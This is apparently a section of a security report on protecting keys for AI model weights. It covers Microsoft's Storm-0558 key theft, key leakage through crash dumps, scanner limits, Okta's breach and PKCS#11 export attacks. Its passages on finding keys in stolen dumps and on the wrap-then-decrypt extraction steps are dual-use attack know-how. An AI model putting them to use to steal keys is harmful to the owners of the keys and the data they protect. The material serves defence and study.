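2. Microsoft's crash dumps leave out sensitive information and should not have included the signing key. A race condition, a fault that depends on the timing of events inside a program, allowed the key to be in this one.
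3. Microsoft's systems did not detect the key in the dump.
4. Staff believed that the dump contained no keys. They moved it from the isolated production network to a debugging environment on the corporate network, which was connected to the internet. The post described this as consistent with the company's standard process.
5. Software that searches for stray credentials did not find the key there either.
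6. At some point after April 2021, Storm-0558 took over the corporate account of an engineer who had access to this debugging environment.
7. The group took the key from the dump.

Even then, Microsoft presented the last step only as probable. It wrote that, because of its retention policies, it no longer had logs with specific evidence of the group copying the key, and it called the dump "the most probable mechanism by which the actor acquired the key". But the post described the earlier steps, including the key's presence in the dump, as findings of the investigation, and marked several of the underlying faults as corrected. A reader would naturally have concluded that Microsoft had examined the dump and found the key in it.

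### The correction of March 2024

Microsoft had not found such a dump. It told the Board in November 2023 that it had realised soon after publication that the post was inaccurate. It also told the Board early in the review that the errors were "not material". The Board disagreed and repeatedly asked about a correction, but for months Microsoft made no decision on one. On 12 March 2024, just over six months after the original post, Microsoft added a correction above it.

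The main change is the sentence "we have not found a crash dump containing the impacted key material". In the September post, Microsoft had presented an April 2021 crash dump containing the key as a finding, but the new sentence leaves it as only a possibility.

Microsoft also changed its account of the race condition, saying that it affected whether a dump could leave the secure environment in which Microsoft signs tokens, not whether a dump could contain the key. Microsoft had originally used the race condition to explain how the key got into a file that was supposed to leave out sensitive information, and the correction offers no other explanation. The correction also weakens a reassurance in the September post, where the first improvement Microsoft listed was a fix for the race condition that it said had let the key into dumps.

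The third change concerns the move to the debugging environment. Microsoft said it had meant that its process at the time did not prohibit taking dumps out of the secure environment, so the move "could have happened". The correction therefore also describes the move as something that may have happened, rather than something that did. Microsoft now forbids such moves. The company also wrote that its continuing investigations had found limitations in its credential-scanning technology.

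The Board considered the delay serious in itself because customers had relied on the September post to judge their own risk. A company that does not know how a key was stolen cannot tell whether the same route is still open. The Board therefore called the loss of a signing key through unknown means "far more significant" than the loss of a key alone.

### Two readings of the evidence

In the March 2024 correction, Microsoft said its leading hypothesis was still that "operational errors resulted in key material leaving the secure token signing environment", and that the group then reached the key in a debugging environment through the compromised engineering account. This wording no longer mentions a crash dump and could cover other kinds of diagnostic file or a careless copy.

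Some evidence supports the hypothesis. Storm-0558 was in the corporate network in 2021 and was looking for identity information. Microsoft's rules at the time allowed dumps to leave the secure environment. Microsoft also found no evidence of a break-in to the signing system or of a malicious insider. If neither occurred, the key probably left by mistake.

But this last argument depends on complete records. Microsoft had already lost logs to its retention limits, so an intrusion in 2018, for example, could easily have left no surviving trace. The Board found no dump containing the key and no "other evidence of the key having been moved inappropriately". It concluded that Microsoft does not know how or when the group obtained the key. Microsoft had developed the 46 hypotheses itself, and it told the Board that it was still investigating them nine months after the discovery.

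The Board also reports that Microsoft stopped considering the crash-dump theory more probable than the alternatives once it realised it had no evidence of the key in a dump. This fits awkwardly with a leading hypothesis in which the key ends up in a debugging environment, since crash dumps are an obvious reason for a key to be there. Microsoft may think that several kinds of mistake together are more likely than any other explanation, though no single one stands out, but it has not said so publicly.

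The two positions are compatible, because Microsoft offered its best guess about the cause and the Board described what anyone can demonstrate. That guess is plausible, but the evidence for it is circumstantial, so the cause should count as unknown.

No later finding has established how the group got the key. In April 2025, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) still referred only to "attack vectors that we suspect the actor used". As of June 2026, the corrected post showed no update after March 2024. Neither Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) nor the summary in its *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) discusses the question.

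### Whether the key was in an HSM

Neither Microsoft nor the Board has stated that the key was in an HSM when the group obtained it, and several details suggest it was not. The Board wrote that Microsoft "insufficiently protected" the key material of its consumer system, and named dedicated HSMs as one way to reduce the risk. In July 2023, Microsoft reported that it had since moved its consumer signing keys to the key store used for its enterprise systems, which it described as hardened. It announced HSM storage for both sets of keys only in September 2024, and described that system as newly implemented. The crash-dump hypothesis also fits a key in ordinary memory better than one in an HSM.

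The case is the best public evidence of what happens after a key has left its owner's control, but it isn't evidence that someone defeated an HSM.

### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft made its first changes within weeks. It revoked all the consumer signing keys that were valid at the time of the incident and issued new ones from updated systems, which it had isolated further from its corporate network. It also added monitoring and automated alerts for activity involving keys.

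In November 2023 Microsoft announced the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme. SecurityWeek reported at the launch that Microsoft planned to move its identity signing keys into hardened Azure HSMs and confidential computing, so that they would stay encrypted even while in use.

Microsoft had completed the HSM part by the following autumn. It announced in its *September 2024 progress report* (2024) that it now generated, stored and automatically rotated its consumer and Entra ID token-signing keys in Azure's managed HSM service, for both its public cloud and its US government clouds. It had created all the current keys in the new system, so none had previously been kept in weaker storage. Automatic rotation removes the manual process behind the 2021 outage. Microsoft had also begun to keep security logs for its identity infrastructure for two years, covering all audit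 events over the life of the current signing keys.

The September 2024 report also described a way to recognise forged tokens. Microsoft puts proprietary data into its genuine tokens, so a token without that data is suspect. Only some services used this check at the time. A thief who studied genuine tokens might learn to copy the data, but the check may let Microsoft notice a forgery before a customer reports it.

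Microsoft next worked to protect the machines that do the signing. By April 2025, it had moved its consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines, which keep their memory inside a TEE, and was doing the same for the Entra ID signing service. In its overview of the November 2025 progress report, Microsoft said it had moved about 95 percent of the Entra ID signing machines.

Microsoft's signing service may use keys outside the HSM for part of its work, which would explain why so much effort went into protecting the memory of other machines. The April 2025 post says the keys were moved to HSMs "and virtualization-based security in Windows", and SecurityWeek's report that keys stay encrypted during processing suggests something similar. The Board accepted that traditional HSMs may not be practical at every scale. Microsoft's progress reports do not make clear whether the HSM performs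 every signature or releases keys to protected machines. If it releases them, its log would record only each release, not each signature, just as a key service's log records only the release of data keys.

Microsoft also released updated libraries to address the validation flaw, which automatically check whether a key is the right one for the account. The share of Entra ID tokens for Microsoft's own applications that pass through its standard code rose from 73 percent in September 2024 to 90 percent in April 2025 and more than 94 percent in November 2025. The rest still depend on other code, and a mistake in such code let a consumer key open enterprise mail.

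Progress on stray credentials is harder to judge. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025), posted on 10 November under the same title as April's post, reports that the company detects and removes 99.5 percent of live secrets in code. It gives no figure for crash dumps or debugging systems, where Microsoft's leading hypothesis places the stolen key.

The most recent report, of July 2026, adds little on signing keys. Microsoft counts three of the programme's objectives as having reached their target state, but its summary gives no new figure for the signing machines. The summary describes Azure Integrated HSM, a security chip that Microsoft designed and builds into its cloud infrastructure, as protection for the keys of "cloud and AI workloads". Microsoft says the chip is meant to keep encryption keys within secure hardware.

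## How keys end up in crash dumps and other diagnostic files

Microsoft's leading hypothesis is that its signing key reached a debugging environment by mistake. This is still unproven, but researchers have shown that keys can leave a machine this way. If a program crashes while a key is in its memory, the crash dump can contain a usable copy of the key. The key service does not log the crash or any later copying of the dump.

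### Keys in ordinary memory

A key that stays inside an HSM can't appear in a server's crash dump, because the dump covers only the server's own memory. But many keys are loaded into ordinary memory. Some programs sign or decrypt with a key they hold there, which is cheaper and often faster than calling an HSM. Every server that loads the model also receives the data key. Even if a program erases its own copy of a key, others may remain, because libraries and the operating system copy data as they pass it along.

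In 2004, Chow, Pfaff and colleagues tracked such copies in *Understanding Data Lifetime via Whole System Simulation*. They simulated a complete computer, marked a password as it entered the system, and followed the marks from byte to byte through memory and the processor's registers. They tested the Mozilla browser, the Apache web server with a Perl script, and the Emacs text editor, then ran two smaller tests on Windows 2000. In every test, readable copies of the password remained in memory after the program had finished with it. Some copies were outside the programs' control. For example, the Linux kernel used typing as a source of randomness and kept recent keystrokes in a queue of 256 entries until newer data replaced them.

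A program can overwrite a secret after its last use, but the compiler may remove that step without anyone noticing. Compilers speed programs up by removing instructions that don't affect the result, and overwriting memory that the program will never read again seems to have no effect. Chow and colleagues report that compilers from Borland, Microsoft and GNU all removed such overwrites, and that this affected a great deal of software, including cryptographic libraries by experienced programmers. Operating systems now offer erasing functions that compilers leave alone, but programmers have to know to use them.

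In *Shredding Your Garbage*, Chow, Pfaff and colleagues (2005) measured how long data stays in memory after the memory is released. They filled memory with recognisable 20-byte stamps on three computers in everyday use, released it and counted the surviving stamps once a day. Between 2 and 4 megabytes of stamps remained at the start, and between 23 kilobytes and 3 megabytes remained after 14 days. Even 23 kilobytes can hold about 700 encryption keys. On the machine with the least data left, a Linux server, most of the long-term survivors were in small gaps that new data never filled.

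Those computers are two decades old, and results may be better or worse on a current server. But the experiments show why a developer can't assume a key is gone from memory just because the program no longer needs it.

### What different dumps contain

A dump may cover one failed program or the whole machine. Linux calls the first kind a core dump. Microsoft's *Memory dump file options* and *Varieties of Kernel-Mode Dump Files* describe the several sizes of whole-machine dump that Windows offers. The last column of the table is inferred from the contents.

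| Dump | Contents | Secrets it could hold |
|---|---|---|
| Small system dump, 64 KB | The error, a list of drivers, and the state of the processor and of the thread that stopped | A key only if the failing system code was handling one |
| Kernel dump | Memory of the operating system's core and its drivers, but not of ordinary programs | Disk-encryption keys, and data in the system's buffers |
| Active dump | Somewhat less than a complete dump, with similar information for most purposes | Much the same as a complete dump |
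| Complete dump | All system memory | Every key and all readable data in that memory |
| Dump of one program | Some or all of that program's memory | The program's data keys and whatever it has decrypted |

A smaller dump is safer on average, but even a 64-kilobyte dump is 2,000 times the size of a key. Microsoft warns that a small dump may not reveal errors that the running thread did not directly cause, so engineers investigating a difficult fault have a good reason to ask for a larger one.

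Windows overwrites the old complete dump when it writes a new one, whereas it keeps each small dump under a dated name. Overwriting removes the copy on the failing machine but not any copy that someone has already sent elsewhere.

### Who can read a dump on the failing machine

A dump is first stored on the disk of the machine that failed, where file permissions are supposed to protect it. In May 2025, the security company Qualys disclosed timing flaws in two Linux crash handlers, the programs that collect dumps (Qualys, 2025). The flaws affected Apport, which Ubuntu uses, and systemd-coredump, the default on Fedora and Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 and 10. Crash handlers normally let only the administrator account read sensitive dumps, but these flaws let an ordinary user of the machine read the dump of a privileged program.

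Qualys' technical advisory *Local information disclosure in apport and systemd-coredump* (2025) reports that the company obtained the stored password hashes of a machine's users from a small program that checks passwords. A second weakness in systemd-coredump exposed the memory of background services that start with full administrator rights. From one of these services, Qualys obtained half of the private key that a server uses to prove its identity to people who log in remotely. The company expected more work to yield more secrets.

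*Apport local information disclosure vulnerability fixes available* (Galland, 2025) gives the Apport flaw a severity score of 4.7, or medium, because an attacker needs access to the machine and the attack is complex. That rating is reasonable for most computers, but on a server that decrypts model weights, intruders with minor accounts are among the people the permissions are meant to stop. The flaw affected every Ubuntu release since 2016, and systemd-coredump needed a fix for a similar problem in 2022, so developers shouldn't rely on permissions alone.

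### Redaction

Before anyone moves a dump, software can try to remove the sensitive parts. *Privacy-Preserving Redaction of Diagnosis Data through Source Code Analysis* (2024) reports that common methods miss some sensitive data and delete harmless data that engineers need. It proposes examining the program's source code to trace where each item in a log message comes from, then redacting the item according to how sensitive that origin is.

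Redaction suits logs because a programmer chose what each log message contains. But a crash dump copies memory indiscriminately, so to redact a key from it, the software has to know where every copy is, including those left behind in libraries and system buffers.

### Why secret scanners miss encryption keys

A scanner can provide a second check by searching the finished file for credentials. Most scanners were designed to catch passwords and access tokens in source code. Mishra (2026) explains in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* that a typical scanner has a table of text patterns, usually with a fallback that looks for strings that seem random. Patterns work well when a credential has a fixed format. For example, a token for the email service SendGrid starts with "SG." and continues with two parts of 22 and 43 characters.

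An AES-256 key is 32 random bytes with no format. Every possible value is valid, and nothing in memory needs to label it as a key. A private signing key stored in a text file often has a header that identifies it, but a program that has loaded the key may hold only the numbers.

The fallback doesn't help much either. Scanners commonly measure randomness as entropy, which depends on how evenly the different byte values occur. A 32-byte string can score at most 5 bits per byte, because it contains at most 32 different values. A random key typically scores about 4.9, but so does a 32-byte piece of any compressed or encrypted file, and a large server's memory contains many such pieces. If a scanner tests a two-terabyte dump at every eighth byte and raises a false alarm at one position in a million, it will produce 250,000 false alarms, which is more than anyone will check.

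Secret scanners miss many credentials even in source code, which they were built to search. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) tested nine scanners on 818 public code repositories with 15,084 known secrets. Gitleaks found the most, at 88 percent, but fewer than half of its alerts were correct. GitHub's own scanner had the most accurate alerts, with 75 percent correct. Basak and colleagues traced the misses to faulty patterns, skipped file types and missing rules.

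More recent results are no better. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) tested nine production scanners on web applications. The best found 77.8 percent of the credentials, and one with fairly accurate alerts found only 20.6 percent. Small details can greatly affect detection. Mishra tested a scanner with 43 rules that detected at least 99.76 percent of credentials in ten kinds of surrounding text, but only 52.33 percent when the credential ended in a hyphen.

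All three tests used text, mostly credentials with a recognisable form. Detection is likely to be far worse for raw keys in binary memory.

A developer can search for its own keys, which gives it an advantage over a general-purpose scanner. The provisioning program could store a hash of each data key it creates, and the hash would be useless to a thief. A scanner could later hash every 32-byte stretch of a dump and compare the results with the stored hashes. A two-terabyte dump has about two trillion such stretches. At ten million hashes per second on each processor core, the scan would take 56 hours on one core or under an hour on 64. It would produce essentially no false alarms, but it would miss a key that the program had split or stored in an altered form.

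### How well a thief can search

Someone who has stolen a dump still has to find the key in it, and researchers have worked on this problem since the 1990s. Shamir and van Someren (1999), in *Playing 'Hide and Seek' with Stored Keys*, proposed looking for unusually random regions, since program code and text are much more regular than keys. This narrows the search but also picks out compressed data, which looks random too.

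Later methods find a key by looking for a table that encryption programs compute from it. Before using an AES-256 key, a program normally expands the 32-byte key into a 240-byte table, which starts with the key itself and continues with bytes derived from it by fixed rules. The expansion makes encryption faster, and programs often keep the table for as long as they use the key. Random data almost never follows these rules, so the table is far easier to recognise than the key alone. By 2008, published tools could use such tables to find the keys of several common disk-encryption products in a copy of a computer's memory, even if the copy contained errors.

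Machine learning can also help find keys when the table is absent or the format is unknown. *Bridging the Semantic Gap in Virtual Machine Introspection and Forensic Memory Analysis* (2025) describes a method that Fellicious and colleagues published in 2022 for OpenSSH, a common remote-login program. It divides the program's memory into 128-byte slices, discards repetitive ones and uses a trained classifier to pick those likely to contain a key. The classifier found 99.62 percent of the slices with keys, and extraction took about 0.4 seconds per dump. According to *Predicting SSH keys in Open SSH Memory dumps* (2024), the method can cut the memory to be searched to less than 2 percent of the original. These figures apply only to OpenSSH, on which the classifier was trained, and a different serving program would need new training data.

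False alarms matter much less to a thief than to a company scanning for keys. A thief who also has an encrypted weight file can test each candidate key on it, and the integrity check in AES-GCM reveals which one is right. A clean scan is therefore poor evidence that a dump is safe. The developer can still use the same techniques defensively by searching for expanded AES tables before a dump leaves the production network.

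### Transfer and the debugging environment

Moving a dump to the debugging environment can remove most of the protection around it. Microsoft says staff on its production network need background checks, dedicated accounts, secure workstations and hardware login tokens, get access only when they need it, and can't use email, conferencing or web research. Its corporate network also requires secure logins and devices but allows all three activities, which Microsoft acknowledges expose users to targeted phishing and token-stealing malware. If a dump moves from production to the corporate network, a thief can get it by taking over an engineer's everyday account.

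Dumps have also ended up in places their owners may not have expected. Chow and colleagues mention a Solaris file-transfer server that wrote its dumps, including passwords, to a folder where anonymous visitors could download them. They also note that crash-reporting tools such as Dr. Watson in Windows could send application data to an outside company.

A dump forgotten in storage remains useful to a thief for as long as its key can decrypt anything. That may be longer than the developer keeps its access logs, in which case nobody can later determine who read the file.

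### Okta's support files

Okta, a company that manages logins for other organisations, lost live credentials through diagnostic files in 2023. The files were browser recordings called HAR files, not crash dumps. Okta's support staff routinely ask customers for these files to reproduce a fault (Okta, 2023). A HAR file can include session tokens, which let anyone who copies them act as the logged-in user.

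Bradbury (2023), then Okta's chief security officer, gives the company's account of the breach in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*. Between 28 September and 17 October, an intruder had access to support files associated with 134 customers, fewer than 1 percent of the total. The intruder used session tokens from some of these files to take over the sessions of five customers.

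The intruder got into Okta's support system through a service account that could view and update support cases. An Okta employee had signed in to a personal Google profile on a work laptop, and the browser had saved the service account's password to that profile. Okta thinks the intruder most likely compromised the employee's personal Google account or a personal device. The intruder did not need to breach Okta's main login service, which was separate from the support system.

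Okta logged the downloads but did not find them in the log for 14 days. Its investigators were searching for the type of entry created when someone opens a file from within a support case. The intruder had opened files from the system's general file list, which created a different type of entry. The security company 1Password had reported suspicious activity on 29 September and another, BeyondTrust, on 2 October. On 13 October BeyondTrust supplied a suspicious network address, which led Okta to the entries it had missed. Okta did not find some of the downloads until 19 October because it received the last hours of the log late.

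Okta could limit the damage by revoking the stolen tokens, and the affected customers could notice strange activity in their own accounts. If a developer's data key leaked through a support file and the thief already had the encrypted weights, the developer could not limit the damage by revoking the key or notice the thief decrypting the weights. Its best evidence might be the file store's download log, so it would need to know every way that system records a download.

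### Dumps that contain the weights

A crash dump from a serving program can be worse than a leaked key. The program may have both the data keys and the decrypted weights in memory when it crashes, so someone who steals the dump may not need a key at all. The key log shows only the server's legitimate request at startup.

The following estimate uses an invented but realistic server with two terabytes of ordinary memory and eight accelerators, each with 192 gigabytes of its own memory. The accelerators hold about 1.5 terabytes in total, so the two-terabyte model from the earlier illustration doesn't fit on one server. The developer splits it between two, with one terabyte of weights on each.

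| What the dump covers | Approximate size | What a thief could get |
|---|---|---|
| Serving program's ordinary memory, without weights | 50 GB (assumed) | Data keys, if the program has not erased them |
| All ordinary memory | 2 TB | Data keys, and weights left over from loading |
| Ordinary and accelerator memory | 3.5 TB | Half of the model, and possibly the data keys |

Standard system dumps cover ordinary memory, while dumping accelerator memory takes separate tools. Ordinary dumps can still contain weights, because the program in the reference design decrypts them on the main processor before moving them to the accelerators. If the program crashes halfway through loading, or keeps a copy in ordinary memory to speed up restarts, a dump may include much of the server's share of the weights.

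The size of a complete memory dump offers some protection. Before Windows can write one, it needs a paging file as large as the machine's entire memory plus 257 megabytes, and other systems also need space for the data. Writing two terabytes at five gigabytes per second takes nearly seven minutes, and the server can't handle requests during that time. Many operators would turn off complete dumps for this reason alone. Limits on outbound traffic would also slow the theft of such a large file. But if the developer exempts diagnostic files from those limits so that engineers can receive them, the weights can leave the same way.

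The 50-gigabyte dump is the more likely problem. It is small enough for an engineer to request and copy, and it could include all the model's data keys. A thief would still need the encrypted weights.

A TEE prevents the host machine from writing the serving program's memory to a readable dump, unless someone has enabled a debug mode. The software inside the TEE can still write its own dump and send it out.

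### Defences and what they cost

Leaving the weights out of dumps is probably the easiest improvement. Linux lets a program mark regions of memory for exclusion, and engineers rarely need the weights to find a software fault. If they suspect the weights are damaged, they can compare checksums on the server. Excluding keys is less reliable, because programmers can mark only the copies they know about.

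Erasing keys promptly also has little effect on performance. Chow and colleagues modified Linux so that the compiler, libraries and kernel automatically cleared memory when it was released, and most workloads slowed down by about 1 percent. Data then lasted at most about 1.35 times as long as the program needed it, usually less than a second, whereas unmodified systems commonly kept it 10 to 100 times as long as necessary. In the earlier study, a small change to Mozilla's text-handling code halved the amount of password data left in its memory.

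Erasure can't protect a key that is in use when the program crashes. If the example server decrypts its terabyte of weights at ten gigabytes per second, it needs the data keys for 100 seconds. With one reload a week, the keys are in memory less than 0.02 percent of the time. The chance that a crash captures them is probably higher, because programs often fail during startup. Erasing the keys also doesn't protect the weights, which must stay in memory for as long as the server runs.

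Disabling dumps altogether prevents the file from being written, but engineers then lose their best evidence about faults they can't reproduce. Until administrators could install fixes for the 2025 Linux flaws, Qualys recommended a setting that stops dumps from privileged programs and from services that start with full rights and then drop them. The company warned that nobody could then analyse crashes in those programs, and advised testing the setting before wide use. The setting would not cover a serving program that runs under an ordinary account, so a developer would have to disable those dumps separately. A sensible compromise is to disable full dumps on servers that hold real weights and try to reproduce faults on test servers with a model that has no value, though some faults will appear only under real load.

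When engineers do need a real dump, they can examine it inside the production environment, as Microsoft's rules now require. This keeps the dump behind strong access controls, but engineers must work without their usual tools and web searches, and more of them need access to production. They will also want to take out notes and extracts, which the developer has to check as well, because even a short extract can contain a key.

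The most thorough way to protect the key is to keep it out of ordinary memory. Calling a distant HSM for every operation is slow, which is one reason programs load keys themselves. Microsoft says its built-in Azure HSM chips avoid both this delay and exposing the keys. If such a chip decrypted the weight files, the data key would not appear in a dump of the server's memory. But the chip would have to be fast. A terabyte of weights would take nearly 17 minutes to load at one gigabyte per second, compared with 100 seconds at ten gigabytes per second.

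The decrypted weights would still leave the chip and enter the server's memory, where a dump could capture them. The central log would record only the release of the data key to each chip, so the developer would need a log from every chip to count the decryptions.

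## Keys that the hardware is allowed to export

A key that stays inside an HSM cannot turn up in a server's crash dump, but the HSM will export the key if the key's settings permit it. Owners have ordinary reasons to permit export, such as needing the same key in a second HSM or wanting an encrypted copy in storage. An intruder who takes over a program that uses the HSM may then be able to export the key with a documented command, without breaking into the device.

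### The settings that govern export

The most popular standard interface to HSMs is PKCS#11, a set of commands first proposed in 1995. Smart cards and USB security tokens also use it. According to *A Formally Verified Configuration for Hardware Security Modules in the Cloud* (Focardi and Luccio, 2021), the standards body OASIS took it over in 2012. OASIS approved the newest version, 3.2, in 2026.

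A program that uses PKCS#11 refers to each key by a handle, which identifies the key without revealing its value. Every key also has attributes, mostly yes-or-no settings, that determine what the HSM will do with it. Five of them bear on export:

- **Sensitive** means that the HSM does not reveal the key in plain form. The owner can turn this on later but cannot turn it off.
- **Extractable** means that the HSM may export the key wrapped under another key. The owner can turn this off later but cannot turn it back on.
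- **Wrap with trusted** means that the HSM may export the key only under a wrapping key that the security officer, the device's administrator, has marked as trusted. The owner can turn this on but not off. It is off by default, according to Cryptsoft's *Cryptographic Token Interface Standard*, a copy of an earlier version.
- **Always sensitive** and **never extractable** only record history. The HSM maintains them itself and no user can set them.

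Suppose an administrator creates an extractable key and turns off the extractable setting a minute later. The key can no longer leave the hardware, but "never extractable" stays false, because someone could have exported a copy during that minute. An auditor can therefore use the two history attributes as evidence of a key's past.

The other three settings work in combination:

| Sensitive | Extractable | Wrap with trusted | What the HSM may release |
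|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Either | The plain key |
| No | No | Either | Nothing, though some devices have got this wrong |
| Yes | Yes | No | A copy wrapped under any wrapping key, including one that an intruder controls |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A copy wrapped under a trusted key only |
| Yes | No | Either | Nothing |

A key marked "sensitive" can therefore still leave the device in wrapped form, and anyone who can unwrap it has the key.

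Other attributes determine whether a key can encrypt data, decrypt data, wrap other keys or unwrap them. The standard lets a key's owner turn these attributes on and off fairly freely, which causes most of the problems that follow.

### Wrapping a key and then decrypting it

Clulow (2003), in *On the Security of PKCS #11*, showed how to get a sensitive key out of a device in plain form with legal commands. Suppose an intruder has taken over a program with access to the HSM, and the HSM holds a key-encryption key, K, which is sensitive and extractable. In the simplest version, the intruder does the following:

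1. They create a new key in the HSM, W, and give it permission both to wrap keys and to decrypt data.
2. They ask the HSM to wrap K under W. The HSM returns the ciphertext c = E_W(K).
3. They send c back as if it were ordinary data and ask the HSM to decrypt it with W. The HSM returns D_W(c) = K, the plain key.

Focardi and Luccio call the attack "astonishingly trivial". The HSM cannot detect that c contains a key, because a wrapped key looks like any other ciphertext. K is still marked as sensitive at the end, and nobody has changed any of its settings.

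The intruder may not need to create W. A developer might allow its key-encryption key to wrap new data keys and also decrypt them later, since the key is meant for both tasks. The intruder could then use that key to expose every other extractable key that the program can reach in the same HSM.

Clulow noted that the target has to be exportable. If K is not extractable, the HSM rejects step 2. Clulow also found two other attacks that worked on keys marked both sensitive and unextractable, but these relied on DES, an old cipher with 56-bit keys. In one, the intruder uses a PKCS#11 command to create 65,536 variants of the target, each differing from it in a known way. Finding any one variant reveals the target, so the search takes about 2^39 attempts on average instead of 2^55. The same shortcut on an AES-256 key would still leave about 2^239 attempts, too many to be feasible.

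Clulow also found that the standard allowed a device to wrap a long key under a shorter one. Anyone who obtained the wrapped copy could search for the shorter key on their own computers and then unwrap the longer one, so the longer key was only as safe as the shorter one.

Official guidance still does not mention wrap-then-decrypt. OASIS's *PKCS #11 Cryptographic Token Interface Usage Guide Version 3.2* (2025) warns that a rogue program may steal a user's PIN or alter commands on their way to the device. It then says that such attacks cannot compromise a sensitive key, "since a key that is sensitive will always remain sensitive". The key does stay labelled as sensitive, but a rogue program that can send a wrap command and a decrypt command can still get its value if the key is extractable. Focardi and Luccio had criticised the same sentence in the 2014 edition.

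### Repairs that opened new gaps

The obvious fix is to forbid any key from having both wrap and decrypt permissions. Delaune, Kremer and Steel tested whether this was enough in *Formal Analysis of PKCS#11*. They wrote a mathematical model of the core commands and gave an imaginary intruder full control of a user's session. They then used a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach, to search for any sequence of commands that would reveal a sensitive key. Whenever it found one, they tightened the rules and ran it again.

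| Change to the model | What the model checker found |
|---|---|
| Only the standard's own rules | Wrap-then-decrypt |
| No key may both wrap and decrypt | The intruder encrypts a key of their own, imports it by unwrapping, and wraps the target under it |
| No key may both encrypt and unwrap | The intruder makes a second copy of a wrapping key inside the device, then wraps the target with one copy and decrypts it with the other |
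| No key may both wrap and unwrap | No attack |
| Public-key pairs added | The intruder encrypts their own key under the device's public key, imports it and wraps the target under it |
| Target may leave only under a trusted key | The intruder exports the trusted key first, then the target |
| Trusted key may leave only under a trusted key | No attack |

The rules also had to account for a key's past permissions. If the device checked only current permissions, an intruder could turn on "wrap" for a key, use it to export the target, turn "wrap" off and then turn on "decrypt". Delaune and colleagues therefore made these permissions permanent once turned on.

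The attack with two copies is possible because PKCS#11 attaches attributes to handles rather than to the key itself, and a wrapped key carries no record of its attributes. An intruder can wrap a key, import it again and choose new permissions for the copy. The device then holds one key under two handles with conflicting permissions. The conflict is even harder to spot across two devices that share a wrapping key.

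The last row of the table is good evidence that the configuration is safe, but not a general proof. The model contained only a few keys and handles, and larger versions often needed more than the 4 gigabytes of memory available. The model also left out most details of the ciphers. When Delaune and colleagues added some properties of DES in two further experiments, the model checker found two more attacks, both of which Clulow had already described.

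A more thorough repair would bind a key's attributes to its wrapped form, so that an importer could not change them. Steel proposed this to the OASIS committee in *Secure Key Wrap* (2015). Six years later, Focardi and Luccio wrote that the standard still had no such mechanism. Version 3.2 of the standard adds commands for authenticated wrapping, which Johnson (2023), of the HSM maker Thales, discussed in comments on a draft. Authenticated encryption reveals whether anyone has altered a wrapped key, but by itself it doesn't stop someone with the right permissions from wrapping a key and then decrypting the result.

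### Tests on real tokens

Manufacturers can add their own restrictions to PKCS#11, so an attack on the standard may fail on a real product. In *Attacking and Fixing PKCS#11 Security Tokens* (2010), Bortolozzo, Centenaro, Focardi and Steel checked this with a tool called Tookan. Tookan sends commands to a device to work out which functions it supports, builds a model of the device and gives the model to a model checker. If the model checker finds an attack, Tookan carries it out on the device itself.

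The team tested 17 commercial tokens. Nine were vulnerable, and the other eight had severely restricted functions. Steel, Focardi and colleagues later reported in *Attacking and Fixing PKCS#11 Security Tokens with Tookan* that 10 of 18 devices were vulnerable.

Many of these devices didn't enforce even the basic rules. The project page of secgroup, the Venice university group that took part in the work, lists the first attack that Tookan found on each device. Six of the ten vulnerable devices returned the value of a sensitive key on request. On three others Tookan used wrap-then-decrypt, and on one it read a key that was supposed to be unextractable. Every device that could wrap sensitive keys was vulnerable to some attack, and the safe ones were safe because they could not export such keys.

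The team notified the manufacturers at least five months before publication. RSA issued a security advisory for its SecurID 800 token, Aladdin sent a two-page response, and the others barely replied.

The results are 16 years old, and the devices were smart cards and USB tokens, not the HSMs that a cloud provider would use. However, the project page includes a software simulator of an Eracom HSM, which was vulnerable to wrap-then-decrypt. These results don't show whether current HSMs have the same faults, but they are a good reason to test any device's export settings before relying on them.

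Bortolozzo and colleagues also built a repaired software token, and one of their repairs needs no new cryptography. A key created in the device may either wrap and unwrap other keys or encrypt and decrypt data, but not both. An imported key may only encrypt data and unwrap keys. Importing a key therefore doesn't help an intruder extract the target key, because the imported key can't wrap the target or decrypt a wrapped copy of it.

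### A verified configuration for cloud HSMs

Fixes that restrict the commands are hard to use in the cloud. A company with its own HSM can turn off dangerous functions or require administrators to visit the machine in person. Cloud HSMs have to work with any program written for PKCS#11, so providers offer the standard commands to everyone. Customers also manage their keys remotely. Focardi and Luccio therefore looked for a safe way to use the full interface despite its flaws.

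They divide users into three groups. Normal users are the accounts of everyday programs, which an intruder is most likely to take over. Key managers create the wrapping keys, and the security officer marks those keys as trusted. Only administrators or special management software may use the accounts of key managers and the security officer. The configuration has five rules:

1. Every sensitive key is either unextractable or exportable only under a trusted key.
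2. The security officer marks a key as trusted only if a key manager created it for that purpose.
3. Such a key may wrap and unwrap other keys but never encrypt or decrypt data.
4. It is unextractable from the start.
5. The key manager creates it inside the device and never imports it.

Each rule for trusted keys blocks a known attack. A trusted key cannot decrypt data, which prevents the wrap-then-decrypt attack, where an intruder exports a key encrypted under a second key and then uses that second key to decrypt it. An intruder also cannot get their own imported key marked as trusted, or export a trusted key and re-import it with different permissions.

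Focardi and Luccio then used Tamarin, an automated prover for security protocols, to prove that normal users can never learn a sensitive key if everyone follows these rules. Unlike the earlier analysis, the proof holds for any number of users, keys and sessions. It took about 90 seconds on a 2018 laptop.

The proof still depends on several assumptions. The most demanding is that no intruder controls the security officer or a key manager. Clulow pointed out that PKCS#11 lets a security officer reset a user's PIN without a second person's approval. A dishonest officer could reset a key manager's PIN, log in as that manager, create a key that can both wrap and decrypt, and mark it as trusted.

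The HSM must also prevent users from changing the attributes of keys they don't own. Focardi and Luccio found that AWS's CloudHSM supports this, because a key's owner can share it with users who can then use it but not alter it. Their model covers symmetric encryption and wrapping, a large part of PKCS#11 but not all of it. A proof about the rules also does not cover devices that ignore them, as six of the tokens in the Tookan tests did.

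Even when every assumption holds, the configuration protects only the key. An intruder in a normal user's account can use the HSM to decrypt anything that user is allowed to decrypt. Focardi and Luccio still consider protecting the key very important, because an intruder who has to keep using the HSM is easier to detect than one who has a copy of the key.

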